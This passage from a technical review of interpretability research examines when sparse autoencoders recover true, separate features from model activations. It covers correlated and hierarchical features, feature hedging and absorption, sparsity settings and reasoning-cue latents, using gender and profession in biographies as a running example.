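The most important assumption for causal and spurious features is that, for every pair of atoms, at least some fixed share ρ of the texts that contain one lack the other. The proof identifies each atom as the only one shared by all the well-reconstructed combinations that include it. If some of the combinations that include nursing lack female-associated language, nursing is the only atom they all share. Otherwise they share both atoms, and the data identify at most the plane that contains the two directions. Any suitable pair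 of directions in that plane would fit the data, and a single latent would be enough if the two strengths always rose and fell together.

A few exceptions to a correlation may not be enough to guarantee that a dictionary separates the correlated features. The proof requires texts with nursing but without female-associated language to be more common than texts with badly reconstructed combinations of atoms. In an invented example where 0.2% of texts concern nursing and a tenth of these have no female-associated language, the dictionary could do badly on fewer than one text in 5,000. A dictionary may still separate the features when this condition isn't met, but even a correlation that is far from perfect can block the guarantee.

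The order of recovery depends on prevalence, not causal role. Words such as "she" and "her" occur in texts on almost every subject, while nursing vocabulary occurs in very few. An atom that is 100 times rarer needs a dictionary about 100 times as large before the guarantee covers it if α = 2, and about 10,000 times as large if α = 1.5. The theorem therefore guarantees the spurious feature first in the biographies. The order would be reversed for a spurious feature that is rarer than the causal one, such as a watermark on the scans from a single hospital. Researchers can also change the order by training the dictionary on other texts, such as a corpus with a high share of medical writing.

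### When one feature implies another

Many features break the co-occurrence rule in one direction only. Every text about dogs is also about animals, but not the other way round. Peng and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem for families made up of a parent atom and two child atoms, exactly one of which is active whenever the parent is. If a family's prevalence is at least a constant times the tail mass beyond the ⌊m/3⌋ most common families, a dictionary recovers the set of inputs on which each of the three atoms is active. Here m is divided by three because each family takes up three latents.

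The directions are less certain. If atom j is active only when atom i is, then for any λ ≥ 0,

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ).

Both sides have the same number of active features, and these are active on the same texts. So the data can't rule out a child direction with some of the parent subtracted.

The same algebra applies to a corpus in which every nurse is a woman but not every woman is a nurse, with nursing as atom j and female as atom i. A dictionary could detect nursing in exactly the right texts and still learn a nursing direction that contains a negative amount of "female". Setting the nursing latent to zero to remove the profession would then increase the female component of the activation by λzⱼ, and nobody could predict this from the latent's pattern of activity.

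### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a whole text into a single vector for search. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million embedded texts, mostly questions, answers and passages from reference sources. If the recovery principle is right, the common atoms that a small dictionary finds should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

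Of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. The figures were lower at other sizes:

| Latents in the smaller dictionary | Gemini: matched in all larger dictionaries | Nemotron: matched in all larger dictionaries | Gemini: matched in a second run with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
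| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The share falls at 32,768 latents even though only two larger dictionaries remained for comparison. But the number of matched directions keeps growing, as the theory predicts, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881 for Gemini. Part of the agreement depended on the number of active latents, which Peng and colleagues had raised with dictionary size. When they used 128 active latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries too, the shares fell to 58.7% and 63.6%.

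Prevalence predicted fairly well which directions would persist. In the three largest dictionaries that could be tested, a latent that persisted was more common than one that didn't in roughly 80% to 92% of comparisons. The relationship was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

When two dictionaries were trained on different collections of text, for example with and without datasets built from Wikipedia, between 26% and 59% of the directions in one had a match in the other. For principal components the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. Principal components are a weak baseline, though, because those with similar variance can easily rotate into one another when the data change. Some of the collections also overlapped, since one of the five contained the other four. Even so, far more directions matched at this threshold than would by chance in 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions.

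To test whether larger dictionaries replace broad categories with narrow ones, Peng and colleagues looked for latents that detect known categories at several levels, such as a word's first letter and its first two letters, or an organism's class and its family. Average detection at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents, so the larger dictionaries had not lost the broad categories. Cities were a partial exception. No dictionary could reliably detect a city's continent from its name alone, only when the text included a question about which continent the city was in.

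These results support the claim that common features have stable directions, but they are weaker evidence that those directions are atomic. A latent that combined two features that always occur together would also persist as dictionaries grew, and would reappear in any corpus with the same correlation. A match between corpora also doesn't establish the kind of invariance that matters for the biographies, because a direction for female-associated language could be identical in two corpora while its relation to nursing differed completely. The tests used finished text embeddings, and Peng and colleagues describe the activations inside language models as a natural next step.

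### Different seeds, different latents

The best-known evidence against a unique set of features is that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned different features (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Song and colleagues found overlap as low as 30% for standard autoencoders.

The recovery principle explains part of this. It guarantees recovery of only the common atoms, so dictionaries should agree on those and may differ on the rest. The last column of the table is consistent with this. Two 512-latent dictionaries agree on almost everything, while two 32,768-latent ones, which include many more rare features, agree on little more than half. Song and colleagues also found that agreement between runs depends on how frequent a feature is. The principle doesn't explain what the remaining latents are. They could be rare atoms that one run found and the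 other missed, arbitrary mixtures, or signs that there are no atoms in that part of the representation, and each of these would produce the same disagreement.

Some of the instability seems to come from the design of the autoencoder. Song and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched directions from separate runs of a TopK autoencoder on language model activations. This average can't be compared directly with the 30%, which is the share of latents above a threshold.

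Nelson and colleagues name three obstacles in the usual designs. Codes can't be negative, so the dictionary wastes latents on opposite directions. Nothing in training ensures that the dictionary satisfies restricted isometry. And a one-pass encoder may be too simple to find the best sparse code, which is hard to find even when the dictionary is known. They changed the architecture and training to address these obstacles, and the two resulting versions were more stable and reconstructed activations better than the standard TopK autoencoder.

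Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between independent runs because this can be measured without knowing the true features. Such agreement is necessary for finding the true features but not sufficient. For example, two runs on biographies of female nurses and male professors might agree perfectly on a latent that combines gender and profession.

Leask and colleagues make the broader claim that sparse autoencoders do not find a canonical set of units, which Song and colleagues describe as unique, complete and atomic. Under the recovery principle, we would expect this for dictionaries smaller than M, because they can't be complete and their latents may include mixtures of correlated atoms. The disagreement is about what happens as dictionaries grow. If Peng and colleagues are right, the stable part should keep expanding, but their largest dictionaries are too small to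 show whether it would eventually cover nearly everything.

### Features that are not single directions

Other objections concern the equation f(x) = Az(x) itself. Hindupur and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2024), who found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle within a two-dimensional subspace. Seven atoms in one plane, one for each day, would violate restricted isometry, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

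Peng and colleagues reply that correlated atoms can produce such shapes, and they found small sets of latents that trace out the structure of dates and colours. For example, three perpendicular atoms could have strengths 1 + cos(θ), 1 + cos(θ − 120°) and 1 + cos(θ + 120°), where θ completes one full turn each week. The strengths are never negative, and the resulting activations form an exact circle.

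But in this example the three atoms are active together on every day of the week, which is the case the recovery theorem excludes, and none of them stands for a day. An autoencoder trained to use few latents would do better with seven directions, one for each day, than with the three true ones. So the hypothesis can accommodate circular features, but the recovery principle gives no reason to expect a dictionary to find the atoms behind them.

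Hindupur and colleagues object that a dictionary misses concepts that do not fit its encoder's assumptions. The recovery principle doesn't resolve this objection either, because the theorem allows any rule for choosing the active latents, whereas each type of autoencoder restricts that rule. Hindupur and colleagues built an autoencoder called SpaDE for concepts that differ in dimension or that no flat boundary can separate, and it found concepts that the other autoencoders missed. Peng and colleagues used only TopK autoencoders in their main experiments, so some of the agreement between their dictionaries could come from the shared design.

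Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, propose a different equation. They show that, under certain assumptions about how texts arise, a language model's activations are approximately a linear mixture of the log probabilities of concepts given the model's input. A concept with probability 0.99 contributes about −0.01 times its direction, and one with probability 0.001 contributes about −6.9 times. Absent concepts therefore have the largest coefficients in magnitude, whereas an ordinary sparse code sets their coefficients to zero. For this reason, Liu and colleagues apply the sparsity penalty to the probabilities rather than to the coefficients. If all absent concepts had about the same small probability, a constant offset could account for their contributions, and the two equations would be hard to distinguish.

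The difference could matter for spurious features. If activations encode probabilities, a biography that mentions patient care but never indicates gender might still have a high value for "female", because most nurses in the training data are women. The correlation would then be part of each text's representation, and even a dictionary that perfectly separated "nurse" from "female" would still show "female" as active. However, Liu and colleagues' theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it assumes that the text leaves almost no doubt about any concept.

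### How much of a network atoms could explain

Smith distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent many features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent nearly all features that way. He considers the weak form well supported and doubts the strong one. The equation f(x) = Az(x) is a strong claim about the activations, since it holds for every input and leaves no remainder. About 70% of the directions in a mid-sized dictionary persist, which is good evidence for the weak form. This result is compatible with the strong form, but also with a representation that has a stable core of common directions and something less orderly around it.

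In a comment on the essay, Smith adds that linearity and interpretability are independent. A network could consist entirely of atoms that make no sense to people, or it could have understandable features in a format more complicated than directions. He also thinks researchers should try to formulate a testable version of the strong hypothesis. Peng and colleagues have partly done this, because their predictions about dictionaries of different sizes could have proved false.

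Their theory doesn't address the part of Smith's argument about computation. A chess program may rank one move above another because of a long search through possible continuations, without storing the reason in any direction. A network may also have internal variables, like the counter in a program's loop, that have a clear function but correspond to nothing in the text. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* raises a related problem with defining features as the basic elements of the algorithm that a network implements, since there may be no single clean algorithm.

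Finding a unique dictionary would not settle whether sparse methods favour causal features, because uniqueness concerns how the activations are described, not how later layers use them. If a loop counter were an atom and occurred often enough, an autoencoder could recover it in every run. Researchers looking only at the texts that activate it would probably dismiss it as noise, even if changing it altered the network's output more than changing any latent they could name.

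## How the sparsity objective treats features that occur together

The recovery principle guarantees separate latents only for common atoms that often occur apart. For correlated features outside this guarantee, the outcome depends on which dictionary has the lowest training loss and whether training finds it. Even with only two atoms, a dictionary that merges them can have the lowest loss.

### When merging two atoms pays

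Let the atoms a₁ and a₂ be perpendicular unit vectors, each with strength 1 whenever it is active. In the biographies, a₁ could stand for female-associated language and a₂ for nursing. Only a₁ is active in a fraction p₁ of the texts, only a₂ in a fraction p₂, and both in a fraction p₁₂.

Suppose a dictionary has room for two latents. It could be the true dictionary {a₁, a₂}, or it could keep a₁ and replace a₂ with the merged direction b = (a₁ + a₂)/√2, which is in effect a "female nurse" latent. In both cases, the entries of the code are nonnegative and minimise the squared reconstruction error.

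| Active atoms | Share of texts | L1 with {a₁, a₂} | L1 with {a₁, b} | Squared error with {a₁, b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ only | p₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ only | p₂ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Both | p₁₂ | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |

The true dictionary reconstructs every text exactly. The merged one fails only when a₂ occurs alone, because an exact reconstruction would be √2b − a₁, which needs a negative entry. Merging adds p₂/2 to the average error and shortens the code, so it has the lower loss when

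λ[(1 − 1/√2)p₂ + (2 − √2)p₁₂] > p₂/2.

If p₁₂ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.05, merging wins once λ exceeds about 0.09. That is a mild penalty, which on its own would remove only features of strength 0.045 or less. If p₁₂ and p₂ are both 0.25, λ has to exceed about 0.57. (If the penalty also shrinks the codes, as it does in training, the first threshold stays at about 0.09 and the second rises to about 0.71.)

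The threshold depends on the ratio of female to male nurses. The number of women in other jobs, p₁, doesn't affect it, but does determine which atom keeps its own latent. The opposite merger, {a₂, b}, would make errors on every text about a woman who isn't a nurse. Such texts are far more common than texts about male nurses, so the merger with the lower loss keeps a separate latent for "female" and not for nursing. In this example, minimising the loss keeps the spurious feature and sacrifices the valid one. A male nurse's biography then activates the "female nurse" latent at 0.71, and its reconstruction has half of the original nursing content plus a female component of 0.5 that was not in the text.

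Merging can also be partial. Turning the second latent by a small angle θ from a₂ towards a₁ reduces the penalty by about λp₁₂θ and increases the error by only about p₂θ², so some tilt lowers the total loss at any positive λ. With p₁₂ = p₂ = 0.25 and λ = 0.1, the best angle is about 3 degrees. This calculation leaves out a bias term, which can cancel the tilt if the atoms are independent but not if they are correlated.

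### Combined latents when there is room to spare

With a third latent available, the dictionary {a₁, a₂, b} reconstructs everything exactly and still uses b when both atoms are active. The L1 term falls by (2 − √2)p₁₂ and the error doesn't rise, so the combined latent lowers the loss at any λ. It also lowers the loss when the two strengths differ. If m₁ > m₂, the code can use b for the shared part and a₁ for the rest, which reduces the total activation from m₁ + m₂ to m₁ + 0.41m₂. An L0 penalty gives a weaker incentive to learn b, because the number of active latents falls from two to one only when the strengths are equal.

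Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that combined latents can also take the place of latents for rarer features. If a dictionary has three latents for three atoms and the third atom is rare, using the third latent for the first two atoms together may lower the training loss more than using it for the third atom. Adding latents need not solve this, since the new ones can represent the same pair in other proportions. Till explains *feature splitting* in the same way. Researchers at Anthropic had found that a 512-latent dictionary had one latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, while a 16,384-latent dictionary had several narrower ones, such as "the" in texts on topology and abstract algebra. Till interprets the narrower latents as combinations of a word and a topic, which the network may store separately.

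Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the argument on two sets of two known atoms. Each input combined one atom from each set, like a colour and a shape. A small network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, with the atoms of each set pointing in opposite directions. When the two atoms in an input always had equal strength, the autoencoders mostly learned the pairs, and only one of five training runs found any true atom. The autoencoders learned the pairs even more cleanly when the strengths varied independently, although this should have made the atoms easier to identify.

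Anders and colleagues note that two sets of two features is a special case, with as many pairs as atoms. Two sets of ten would have 100 pairs and only 20 atoms, and they expect autoencoders to find the atoms when each pair is rare. But gender and profession are closer to the special case, since two genders and 28 professions give 30 atoms and 56 pairs. A dictionary with a latent for every pair would be less than twice as large as one with a latent for every atom.

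### Hedging when there are too few latents

A dictionary can have latents for common combinations and still lack latents for many rarer features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe how a latent picks up part of the direction of a correlated atom that has no latent of its own. They call this *feature hedging*.

This failure comes from the reconstruction error, which a latent can reduce by tilting towards a feature that occurs with its own. In one of the paper's examples, a dictionary has a single latent, the first atom occurs alone in 30% of inputs, and both atoms occur together in 10%. If the latent points along the first atom, it misses the second whenever both occur, and the average error is 0.10. Turning it 17 degrees towards the second atom reduces the error to 0.07. The sparsity penalty can't prevent this because the tilted latent is active on the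 same inputs.

The result changes if the second atom can also occur alone. In Chanin and colleagues' single-latent autoencoders, positively correlated atoms mixed at λ = 0.001 but not at λ = 0.1. At the higher value, the sparsity penalty prevented mixing because a mixed latent would also have been active when the second atom occurred alone. When the atoms were negatively correlated, the latent contained a negative component of the second atom, and raising λ did not remove it. When the atoms were independent, the latent contained only the first atom, and the bias term absorbed the second atom's average contribution.

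Adding a second latent fixed the problem with both positively and negatively correlated features. This agrees with the two-atom calculation, which gives a merging threshold of about 0.73 for the frequencies in the positively correlated case, far above the λ of 0.001 used.

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. They trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2b, then continued training with and without 64 added latents. If an old latent had included part of a missing feature's direction, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how much the old latents' directions changed along the new ones, beyond the change expected for random directions. The effect was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested. In one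 case the new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute mainly used in such links.

Suppose "female" has a latent and nursing does not. Hedging would mix some of the nursing feature into the "female" latent, so ablating that latent to remove gender would also remove some of the nursing feature. The latent could also include a negative component for surgery, which is negatively associated with women in the biographies. Ablating it would then make a text look slightly more like a surgeon's.

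### Absorption when one feature implies another

If a₂ never occurs without a₁, then p₂ = 0 and merging has the lower loss at any positive λ. For example, a₂ could be "labrador" and a₁ "dog", or a₂ could be "nurse" and a₁ "woman" in a corpus without male nurses. The dictionary {a₁, b} reconstructs every text exactly, and the latent for a₁ stays inactive whenever b is active, because b already includes a₁. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In one example, a latent for words that start with S fails to activate on "short", which has its own latent.

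Absorption can look like a strange exception in an otherwise sensible latent. For example, Chanin and colleagues describe a latent for American cities that does not activate on New York or Detroit. Unlike hedging, absorption affects the encoder and the decoder differently. The parent's decoder direction remains correct, but its encoder learns not to activate when the child is present, and the child's decoder direction takes on part of the parent's direction.

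Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derived a condition that every optimal dictionary must meet. If a dictionary violates it, some small change to the directions and codes would lower the loss. For any two latents, the condition uses the second's entries on all activations where the first is off, after subtracting the second's overall average and rescaling so that "off" becomes −1. The negative of the cosine between the two latents' directions must lie within the range of these values. If one latent (the child) is active only when another (the parent) is, then the child is off whenever the parent is off, and these values are all −1. The cosine must then be 1, so the parent and child have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain two distinct latents where one is active only when the other is.

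Dorrell checked about 3,700 latents from an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small and found no violation of the condition among 14 million pairs. Violations appeared when he applied the same autoencoder to French or German Wikipedia or to computer code. For example, a latent for French loanwords was active across much of French Wikipedia, including everywhere a certain grammatical latent was active. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it assumes ideal codes rather than those a one-pass encoder produces. Even so, it means that researchers can't conclude that a network has no hierarchies because its dictionary has none.

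Absorption is a particular problem for removing bias. If every nurse in the dictionary's training data is a woman, the "female" latent will tend to be inactive on nurses' biographies, and the nursing latent will include a female component. Ablating the "female" latent would then leave gender information in the texts where a biased classifier relies on it, while ablating the nursing latent would remove the profession as well.

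### An L0 that is too low

TopK autoencoders have no λ, but researchers must still choose the number of active latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that the correct number is the average number of atoms active in the data, and that most published autoencoders have too few active latents.

When an input has two active atoms, i and j, of strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, the limit may allow only latent i to be active. Turning latent i by a small amount ε towards atom j then reduces the squared error on that input by about 2εmᵢmⱼ. On other inputs, the turn adds an error proportional to ε². A small enough turn therefore reduces the average error, so the true dictionary isn't a local minimum.

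Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this with five artificial atoms, of which two were active on average. They started an autoencoder at the true dictionary and set L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. When one atom was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four gained a positive component of it, and the component was negative when the correlations were negative. Uncorrelated atoms did not mix, although the proof requires only that atoms sometimes occur together. This difference probably arises because the proof leaves out the bias terms.

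In a larger test with 50 atoms and a true L0 of 11, an autoencoder trained with L0 = 5 reached an error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Every latent in the trained dictionary was affected, whereas one trained with L0 = 18 still had many correct latents. This undermines the usual practice of comparing autoencoders by how well they reconstruct at a given L0, because that comparison would favour the wrong dictionary.

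The evidence from language models is less direct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b and tested them on more than 100 classification tasks, using only a few latents at a time. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200. Below that, the dictionary directions also became more similar to one another, as they had in the toy model. Most of the open-source autoencoders they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

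These results suggest that a stricter sparsity limit mixes causal and incidental features more thoroughly, rather than filtering out the weaker, incidental ones. For example, a male nurse and a female nurse could both activate a latent that combines nursing with some femaleness, and nobody could remove one without the other.

### The wrong optimum or a bad local minimum

Training can fail to find the true dictionary in two ways. A wrong dictionary may have a lower loss than the true one, in which case better optimisation makes the result worse. Or the true dictionary may have the lower loss, but training stops before reaching it. In toy models, researchers can tell these apart by comparing the true dictionary's loss with that of the learned one.

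By this test, hedging, absorption and mixing at low L0 all occur at the optimum of the training objective. Under the limits the researcher set, the mixed dictionary has a lower loss than the true one. In the low-L0 experiment, training moved the dictionary away from the true one even when it started there.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put more emphasis on training that gets stuck. They study *partial minima*, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't reduce the loss. Their simplest example has two perpendicular atoms and two latents. One latent responds to both atoms and reconstructs each as an equal mixture of the two, while the other is *dead* (it never activates). The total error is 1, although a dictionary with zero error exists. They prove that such a minimum exists for every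 assignment of atoms to latents that an encoder can produce and that gives some latent more than one atom. They also show that a hierarchy of concepts makes absorption patterns possible, and explain absorption as one of these partial minima.

This theory is less informative about correlated features. It approximates the true loss by treating each atom separately, which ignores how often two atoms occur together, and it has no L1 term. The approximation is accurate if each of n atoms is active on at most 1/n of inputs, which means at most one active atom per input on average. Tang and colleagues' benchmark has 1,000 atoms, each active on about 1% of inputs, which is about ten times that limit. Dorrell's analysis and the two-atom calculation are more relevant to absorption, and both indicate that escaping local minima would not remove absorption when the loss includes an L1 penalty.

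Local minima do matter in other cases. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with an L0 that started at 2 and moved to the correct value of 11, many latents were still wrong at the end, while autoencoders that started at 20 recovered the true atoms. Tang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B and found that resetting dead latents during training lowered the final loss, so ordinary training had not reached the best solution.

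The toy model of Anders and colleagues may be another example. They also trained autoencoders on data in which 75% of the inputs contained a single atom, and these autoencoders found the true atoms more often, but not reliably. If all strengths equal 1, the L1 total is 1.41 on every input for the learned pairs and averages 1.25 for the true dictionary. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, so the penalty should have favoured the true atoms, and the remaining failures probably came from training.

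The type of autoencoder can also make a large difference. On Tang and colleagues' benchmark, TopK autoencoders recovered 84.9% of the atoms with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Standard ReLU autoencoders recovered none, and their best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.205, compared with roughly 0.15 for random directions. Tying some latents to known directions, a technique called *feature anchoring*, raised TopK recovery of the remaining atoms to 87.6%.

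### How far the remedies go

More latents reduce hedging but allow more absorption and more combined latents. Dorrell shows that, under an L1 penalty, a single latent pointing straight at an activation can reconstruct it with a lower penalty than two latents can. With unlimited latents, an optimal dictionary can therefore have one for every distinct direction in the data, measured from the bias. A female nurse, a male nurse and a woman who teaches nursing would each have their own latent, and none of these would represent nursing in general.

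Choosing a better L0 addresses the mixing caused by too strict a limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest training at several values of L0 and computing the average absolute cosine similarity between dictionary directions. In their toy models, this average was lowest at the true L0. In one layer of Gemma, it was nearly constant over a wide range of L0, so they recommend the method mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. They also advise starting high when L0 changes during training.

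Till had proposed adding much the same quantity to the loss as a penalty. Anders and colleagues tried this in their toy model, but it didn't help, because the learned pairs were spread as far apart as the true atoms and differed only by a rotation. A reader of Till's essay tried a related penalty on a one-layer language model. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828 at a similar L0, but this doesn't show that the latents were any closer to the true features.

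*Matryoshka* autoencoders, proposed by Bussmann and colleagues in 2025, are aimed at absorption. They arrange the latents in nested groups, for example the first 128, the first 512 and so on, and require each group to reconstruct the activation by itself. The loss becomes

Σ_m β_m(‖x − x̂_m‖² + λS_m),

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, S_m is their sparsity penalty, and β_m is the weight of that group. The original version sets every weight to 1. If a "dog" latent in the first group went silent on labradors, the first group would reconstruct labradors badly, so absorption now has a cost. But the first group is also a very small dictionary, and small dictionaries hedge.

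Chanin and colleagues tried to balance absorption and hedging by changing the weights. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group made the two effects nearly cancel. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. At the best compromise, the parent's latent still included part of the most common child and still partly switched off when the rarest child was active.

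On Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and colleagues used five groups and made each group's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger group's. A multiple of about 0.75 did better than a standard autoencoder and an ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder on several tests, including how well single latents detect concepts. However, higher multiples did better on a test of removing spurious features, which measures how far ablating a few latents can correct a biased classifier, such as the one for professors and nurses. They could not explain why. On Tang and colleagues' artificial data, Matryoshka autoencoders recovered 83.7% of the atoms, slightly fewer than TopK autoencoders.

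Nested dictionaries tend to put common, general concepts in the inner groups, so gender would probably end up there and nursing further out. Giving the inner groups more weight should keep the gender latent active on nurses' biographies, where someone correcting the classifier needs it. It would also encourage hedging, in which the gender latent mixes in part of the correlated nursing feature, so ablating that latent could remove some of the nursing content.

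## How sparsity can keep a simple cue and lose a complex concept

Merging and absorption can happen even when each feature has its own direction. Another problem arises when one feature has a single direction and another is spread over hundreds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an L1 penalty then tends to keep the first feature and lose the second, even with a perfect dictionary. Its example is the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out before answering. This text often contains stock expressions like "wait" or "first, I need to", while the reasoning itself varies from problem to problem. A researcher looking for a reasoning latent might therefore find one that detects the word "wait" instead.

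### One direction against many

Ma and colleagues model the activation of a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g.

The cue has direction v₁ and fixed strength a. The rest of the reasoning is b·g, where g has k − 1 independent Gaussian coordinates along directions perpendicular to the cue and to one another. Each coordinate has mean zero and variance 1/(k − 1), so the expected energy (squared length) of b·g is b², however many directions it occupies.

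The model's dictionary consists of exactly these k directions, so any loss must come from the penalty. Because the directions are perpendicular, the earlier result for a single feature without overlap applies to each coordinate, and the cue's coordinate shrinks from a to a − λ/2. The other k − 1 coordinates typically have a size of about b/√(k − 1), so when k is large, most of them fall below the threshold of λ/2 and become zero.

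The theorem states that the expected energy recovered from the rest is at most b²Ψ(u), with

u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b) and Ψ(u) = 2φ(u)/u,

where φ is the standard normal density. The quantity u is the threshold λ/2 measured in standard deviations of one coordinate. With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cue keeps 0.8 of its strength. The table gives the bound for the rest, together with the exact value, which follows from a formula in the proof.

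| Directions the rest occupies (k − 1) | u | Bound on recovered energy | Exact recovered energy | Average number of these directions active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 48% | 15% | 7.9 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 4.6 |
| 400 | 4 | under 0.01% | under 0.001% | 0.03 |

The cue and the rest start with the same energy. With 400 directions, the code of nearly every reasoning text contains only the cue.

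Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK codes. If K latents can be active, the expected share of the energy recovered from the rest is at most K/(k − 1) × (2 log(2(k − 1)) + 2). For K = 32 and k = 400 directions, this bound exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. A direct calculation gives about 37%, far more than the L1 code recovers, because TopK keeps 32 entries however small they are. The share still tends to zero as the number of directions grows with K fixed.

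### Concentrated features and causal features

Under the theorem, a feature with one strong direction would survive and one spread over 400 directions would not, whether the feature is causal or spurious. In the biographies, the penalty could plausibly favour either kind. "She" is a compact cue, while a nurse's work can be described in many ways. But the classifiers of De-Arteaga and colleagues could still predict gender after the obvious words were removed, so part of the gender signal is diffuse too. The penalty might remove that part and keep a compact phrase about the work, such as "patient support".

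The model also fixes the total energy of the behaviour, so each coordinate gets weaker as the number of coordinates grows. If the energy instead grew in proportion to the number of directions, u and the recovered share would stay the same.

The Gaussian assumption matters even more. Because g averages to zero, the cue is the only direction consistently present in reasoning texts. The model therefore contains no single direction for reasoning apart from the cue, and setting λ to zero would not create one. The penalty destroys the information in the other coordinates taken together. For example, someone could use their combined energy to recognise reasoning without the cue, but not once the penalty has set them all to zero.

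Gaussian coordinates are also a bad case for sparse coding, because all of them are active at once. Suppose instead that each reasoning text uses four of the 400 directions, each with strength 0.5. The total energy is still 1, but each active coordinate shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3, and the code keeps 36% of the energy. An orthonormal dictionary isn't necessarily the best one either. If a combination of directions occurs often, an overcomplete dictionary can give it its own latent, and the code then keeps the combination as easily as the cue. Ma and colleagues describe their model as a simplified motivation for experiments, not an account of how autoencoders train.

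### Searching for a reasoning latent

The experiments cover 22 configurations of model, layer, dataset and selection method. Ma and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders for six open models, including Gemma 3 and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They took reasoning texts from 1,000 hard mathematics problems and a broader collection of questions, and comparison texts from the Pile, a large general corpus. They cut every text to at most 64 *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a model reads.

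As in earlier studies of reasoning, they chose latents by contrasting reasoning texts with ordinary ones. They recorded each latent's highest activation in each text and averaged these values for each kind of text. They then divided the difference between the two averages by the pooled standard deviation to get an effect size, Cohen's d. They kept up to 100 latents per configuration, in most cases those with the largest d. In the 14 main configurations, the average d of the chosen latents was between 0.68 and 1.04, so the latents distinguished the two kinds of text.

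The first test was *token injection*. Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which a latent was most active, inserted a few of them into ordinary texts and measured how much its activation rose. They tried eight ways of inserting tokens, such as putting three at the start, scattering them through the text, or adding a common sequence of three, and used the result from the method with the largest effect. In the main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the chosen latents responded with a d of at least 0.2, and between 23% and 66% with a d of at least 0.8, conventionally a large effect. The latents of the two Gemma 2 models were less sensitive, with between 43% and 56% reaching 0.2 and at most 8% reaching 0.8.

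A latent that responds to injected words may also respond to other things in a text. For one layer of Gemma-3-12B, injecting a few words into ordinary texts raised the mean activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 for reasoning texts. But the median rose only from 26.2 to 68.5, less than half the 144.2 for reasoning texts, which is consistent with some sensitivity to context.

Ma and colleagues then examined latents that had not responded to injection, up to 20 per configuration. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro each latent's top tokens and examples of reasoning texts that activated it, and asked what pattern the latent might detect. The model then wrote two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that should activate the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that should not activate it. The first kind counted as a success if the activation exceeded half the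 latent's maximum on the original reasoning texts, and the second if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds.

None of the 248 latents examined in the main configurations qualified as a reasoning feature, nor did any of the 117 from the three additional models. Some of the counterexamples are convincing. For example, two latents in Gemma-3-4B activated on "First, I need to" whether the phrase introduced solving a problem or wiping a table. Neither activated on a paraphrase that worked through the same problem without the phrase.

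### How the selection favours cues

Even without sparsity, contrasting reasoning texts with ordinary texts favours simple cues. Cohen's d is largest for latents that are active in many reasoning texts, and a stock phrase can occur in most of them. Suppose a latent perfectly detects backtracking (abandoning one approach for another), which occurs in 10% of reasoning texts and no ordinary ones. If activations are always 0 or 1, this latent has a d of 0.47. A latent for a phrase that occurs in 60% of reasoning texts and 20% of ordinary ones has a d of 0.89, so it ranks higher although it is much less specific to reasoning.

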